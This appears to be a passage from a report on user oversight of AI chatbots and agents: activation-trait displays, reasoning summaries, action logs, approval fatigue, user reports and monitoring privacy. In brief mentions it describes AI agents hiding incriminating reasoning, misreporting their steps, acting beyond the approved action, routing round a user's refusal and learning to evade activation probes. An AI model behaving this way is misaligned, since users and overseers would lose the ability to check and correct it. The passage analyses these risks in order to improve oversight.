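In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. About half saw a chart of the chatbot's traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, predicted from the model's activations. People needed this help because their own predictions differed significantly from the chart's scores on 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. They expected more honesty and less sycophancy than the chart's scores indicated.

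Participants rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. But those who saw it revised their instructions about as often as those who didn't, ended up with similar chatbots and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

They did report more trust after the chat (5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13). This is weak evidence that the chart increased trust, because the change in trust over the chat did not differ significantly between the groups. The difference in trust after the chat was also the only significant result among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers (p = 0.042). If the chart had no effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one result below 0.05 about 40% of the time. If the effect is real, it may be a problem, since people who trust a chatbot more without understanding it better are easier to mislead.

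Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) report a bigger experiment in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*. They assigned 246 people to a live display, a fixed chart or no display. Participants talked to a chatbot for ten minutes and then rated it on six traits. After every message, the live display updated its history of each trait and highlighted the largest change.

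People with either display gave ratings closer to the model's activation scores than people without one. The effect was modest, at 0.36 standard deviations, so a typical participant with a display did better than about 64% of those without one. People with the live display did better than those with the fixed chart by a similar margin. Only people without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, although they had no better grounds for it.

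The study's main weakness is that it scored people's accuracy against the same measurements the display showed them. Karny and colleagues correctly respond that participants had to judge the whole conversation and could not just copy one reading, but this doesn't show that the readings were right. One participant asked for advice on making friends and gave the chatbot the highest possible score for empathy. The activation score averaged −0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the participant's rating counted as a large error, even though the replies read as supportive.

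The display may have detected something that didn't show in the text, or it may have measured the wrong thing. The researchers had validated the scores mainly on instructions that told the model how empathetic or toxic to be, which is an easier test than a free conversation. The topic may also affect the score. In another chat, the empathy score fell to −0.65 when the participant asked about retirement savings, a question that needs little empathy.

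Few people outside research can use instruments like these. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) gives 11 examples of interfaces to models' internals, and only three, TalkTuner and the two displays from Karny's team, are for ordinary users. For a closed model, the developer would have to supply the readings.

### What users can check without activations

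Most users have to rely on text and on whatever controls the product gives them.

| What the user does | Failures the user may notice | Failures the user will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a summary of the reasoning | The agent misunderstood the goal | A step or motive that the summary leaves out |
| Inspects the action log | A message or purchase the user didn't want | Harm from a long series of ordinary steps |
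| Approves or stops actions | An obviously wrong payment or deletion | Consequences that the request doesn't mention |
| Reports a failure | A loss or an answer the user knows is wrong | Convincing errors, and harm to other people |

A summary of an agent's reasoning can reveal a misunderstanding early. If a user asks an agent to clear out old bookings and the summary mentions next month's flights, the user can stop the agent. But people are poor judges of reasoning that leads to an answer they like. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people flawed chains of reasoning and found that their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer. Missing steps were the hardest errors to detect.

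Users who see only a summary of a model's reasoning can miss misbehaviour, because summaries leave things out by design and newer models may already have left the most incriminating steps out of the reasoning itself. Karny and colleagues also cite earlier research in which explanations increased people's trust even when they didn't reflect how the system had reached its answer. Users can therefore use a summary to spot misunderstandings quickly, but they need other evidence that the work is correct.

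An action log lets users check whether the agent did what they intended. The log should come from the tools the agent used, because the agent's own account may omit or invent steps. The shop's customer would normally see only the reply and the refunds, while a coding agent's user may be able to see every command.

Users who have a log may not read it carefully. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) first studied how 12 people used AI day to day and found that their oversight often lapsed without their knowing it. It then had 36 people program with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no visible sign. Silent failures are harder to catch because, unlike visible ones, they give the user no reason to open the log.

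### Approval prompts and fatigue

An approval prompt makes the user look, at least briefly. Some agents also let the user take over. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, which let people take control of the browser it was using.

Research on security warnings suggests that users will often approve actions carelessly. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), few people read or understand the permissions an app requests when they install it, and many accept familiar-looking consent forms without thinking. With agents, the request may also lack the information users need to judge the action. A customer who approves a $42 refund can't tell from the prompt that an identical one has already gone through. The agent may also carry out a different action from the one the user approved.

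*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people who could observe, approve or veto an agent's actions on websites with manipulative designs. According to research reviewed in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, this kind of oversight helps people avoid manipulation, but it also narrows their attention and takes mental effort.

Frequent prompts make this worse. In an invented case, an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The user would see a harmful request about once every 25 days. At 15 seconds per request, the user would spend about four hours checking for every harmful request that appears. A tired user who approves almost everything might catch 30% of the harmful requests.

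If a monitor instead forwarded only the two riskiest requests a day, and these included 80% of the harmful ones, a user who caught 90% of those would stop 72% of all harmful requests. Fewer prompts would then give better protection, although the other 20% of harmful actions would go ahead without review. Before relying on such a filter, the operator would have to measure both the share of harmful requests it forwards and the share of those that users catch.

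The operator should also be careful about what it learns from approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. An agent that stops asking because the user has said yes 50 times may be mistaking carelessness for permission. The study recommends making consequences clearer, including whether the user can reverse them. It also recommends letting people rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, if a user refuses a card payment, the agent may try a bank transfer instead.

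OpenAI lets the user decide whether to continue when the monitor for its long-running model pauses a session. The company made the first version of its safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt people less. Leaving the decision to the user works well when the question is what the user intended.

Alerting the user works less well when someone else would bear the harm. An employee who wants a job finished may dismiss an alert about an agent that is trying to get into a colleague's computer. A user should always be able to stop an agent, but a serious alert about harm to others should also go to someone who doesn't benefit from the agent continuing.

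### What user reports can measure

Operators learn of some failures only because a user complains. The toilet-paper company learned of its pricing error after a customer questioned it, and another user noticed whole rows missing from a spreadsheet, a problem that no one reading the code had spotted. Users are less likely to report mistakes in their favour. For example, the customer whose agent split an $84 refund in two got the money and has no reason to complain.

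Reports are therefore a bad measure of how often a system fails. If an agent makes an error in 1,000 conversations, 30% of users notice and a tenth of those report it, the shop gets 30 reports. If a model update then makes the errors more convincing, so that only 10% of users notice, reports fall to ten and the system appears to have improved, although it fails as often as before. The shop should use reports to find new kinds of failure, and estimate the failure rate from a random sample of conversations.

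A user's report is most useful if it helps staff find the right run. The product can attach the run's ID automatically and ask the user what they wanted and what happened instead. The user shouldn't have to diagnose the fault. If staff confirm the fault, they can add the case to the test set for the shop's monitors.

### Whether to give users the instruments

Users can often act sooner than anyone else and know things about their situation that no monitor can detect. This is a good reason to give them a stop button, a clear log and a way to undo actions. The case for showing them live readings of activations is weaker, because the experiments show that people like the readings and can learn to predict them, but not that the readings help people avoid harm.

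Showing users these scores could cause harm if people took a low deception score as proof of honesty. A sycophancy warning with a 2% false-alarm rate would give someone who gets 50 replies a day about one false alarm daily, and most people would soon ignore the warnings. Until tests show that a reading predicts real failures, a developer would do better to use it to decide which conversations need a second check.

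Huang and colleagues cite evidence that explanations work better when users ask for them or when something unexpected has happened. They also report that designs that make people think before accepting an answer can reduce overreliance, while ordinary explanations often have little effect. For example, a product could ask users to write down how much they expect to pay before it shows the agent's proposed purchase.

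A model may also learn to evade the instrument, as Viégas and Wattenberg point out. They suggest a social norm against telling a chatbot its own readings. A norm is weak protection when millions of people use a system and developers may train later models on their conversations. If users rate answers partly by what the display shows, and the developer trains on those ratings, the probe's score becomes part of the reward. The developer would need to keep such ratings out of training.

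### Who sees the conversations

Tools that show users what a model infers about them can also reveal those inferences to other people. A passing remark about a symptom might lead a model to infer a chronic illness and start recommending low-salt recipes. Huang and colleagues imagine a tool that lets the user find and correct that assumption. They warn that companies could use the same information for targeted advertising, and argue that users should have the right to see, correct and erase it. A dashboard could reduce this risk by displaying its readings without storing them.

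Ordinary monitoring also exposes users' conversations, often because of a false alarm. In the earlier example of an operator with a million runs a day, more than 99% of one monitor's alarms were false. If staff read every flagged run, nothing would have gone wrong in nearly all the conversations they opened. Having a second model check the alarms first means staff read fewer of these conversations, which protects privacy and saves money.

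How long a conversation is kept depends on who holds it. The 30-day and zero-retention terms that developers offer apply to businesses, and the shop's customer may not know which developer's model the shop uses. The shop can keep its own copy for longer. Flagged conversations can also be kept longer. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms allowed it to keep conversations flagged as violations for up to two years and the related classifier scores for up to seven.

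Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, looks for patterns without having analysts read individual conversations. Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The system groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Clio then drops groups that come from too few people and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Anthropic used it to study about a million conversations and to find networks of accounts producing spam.

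The rule about small groups protects people but hides rare failures. If a group had to include at least 50 customers, the shop would not see a new refund error that had affected only 20. Claude may also leave an important detail out of a summary, or leave in one that identifies someone. A machine still reads every conversation, and some users may object to that even if no person reads them.

Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people do with Claude. In 2025, researchers at Google proposed a related system, Urania, that uses differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can affect the published result. This requires adding random noise, which obscures small groups first, so stronger privacy again makes rare failures harder to find.

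Finding out why an agent failed usually requires reading the conversation. When a user reports a problem, the provider can ask permission for staff to read that conversation. It can also tell the user who will read it and how long they will keep it, and let the user remove anything unrelated before sending it.
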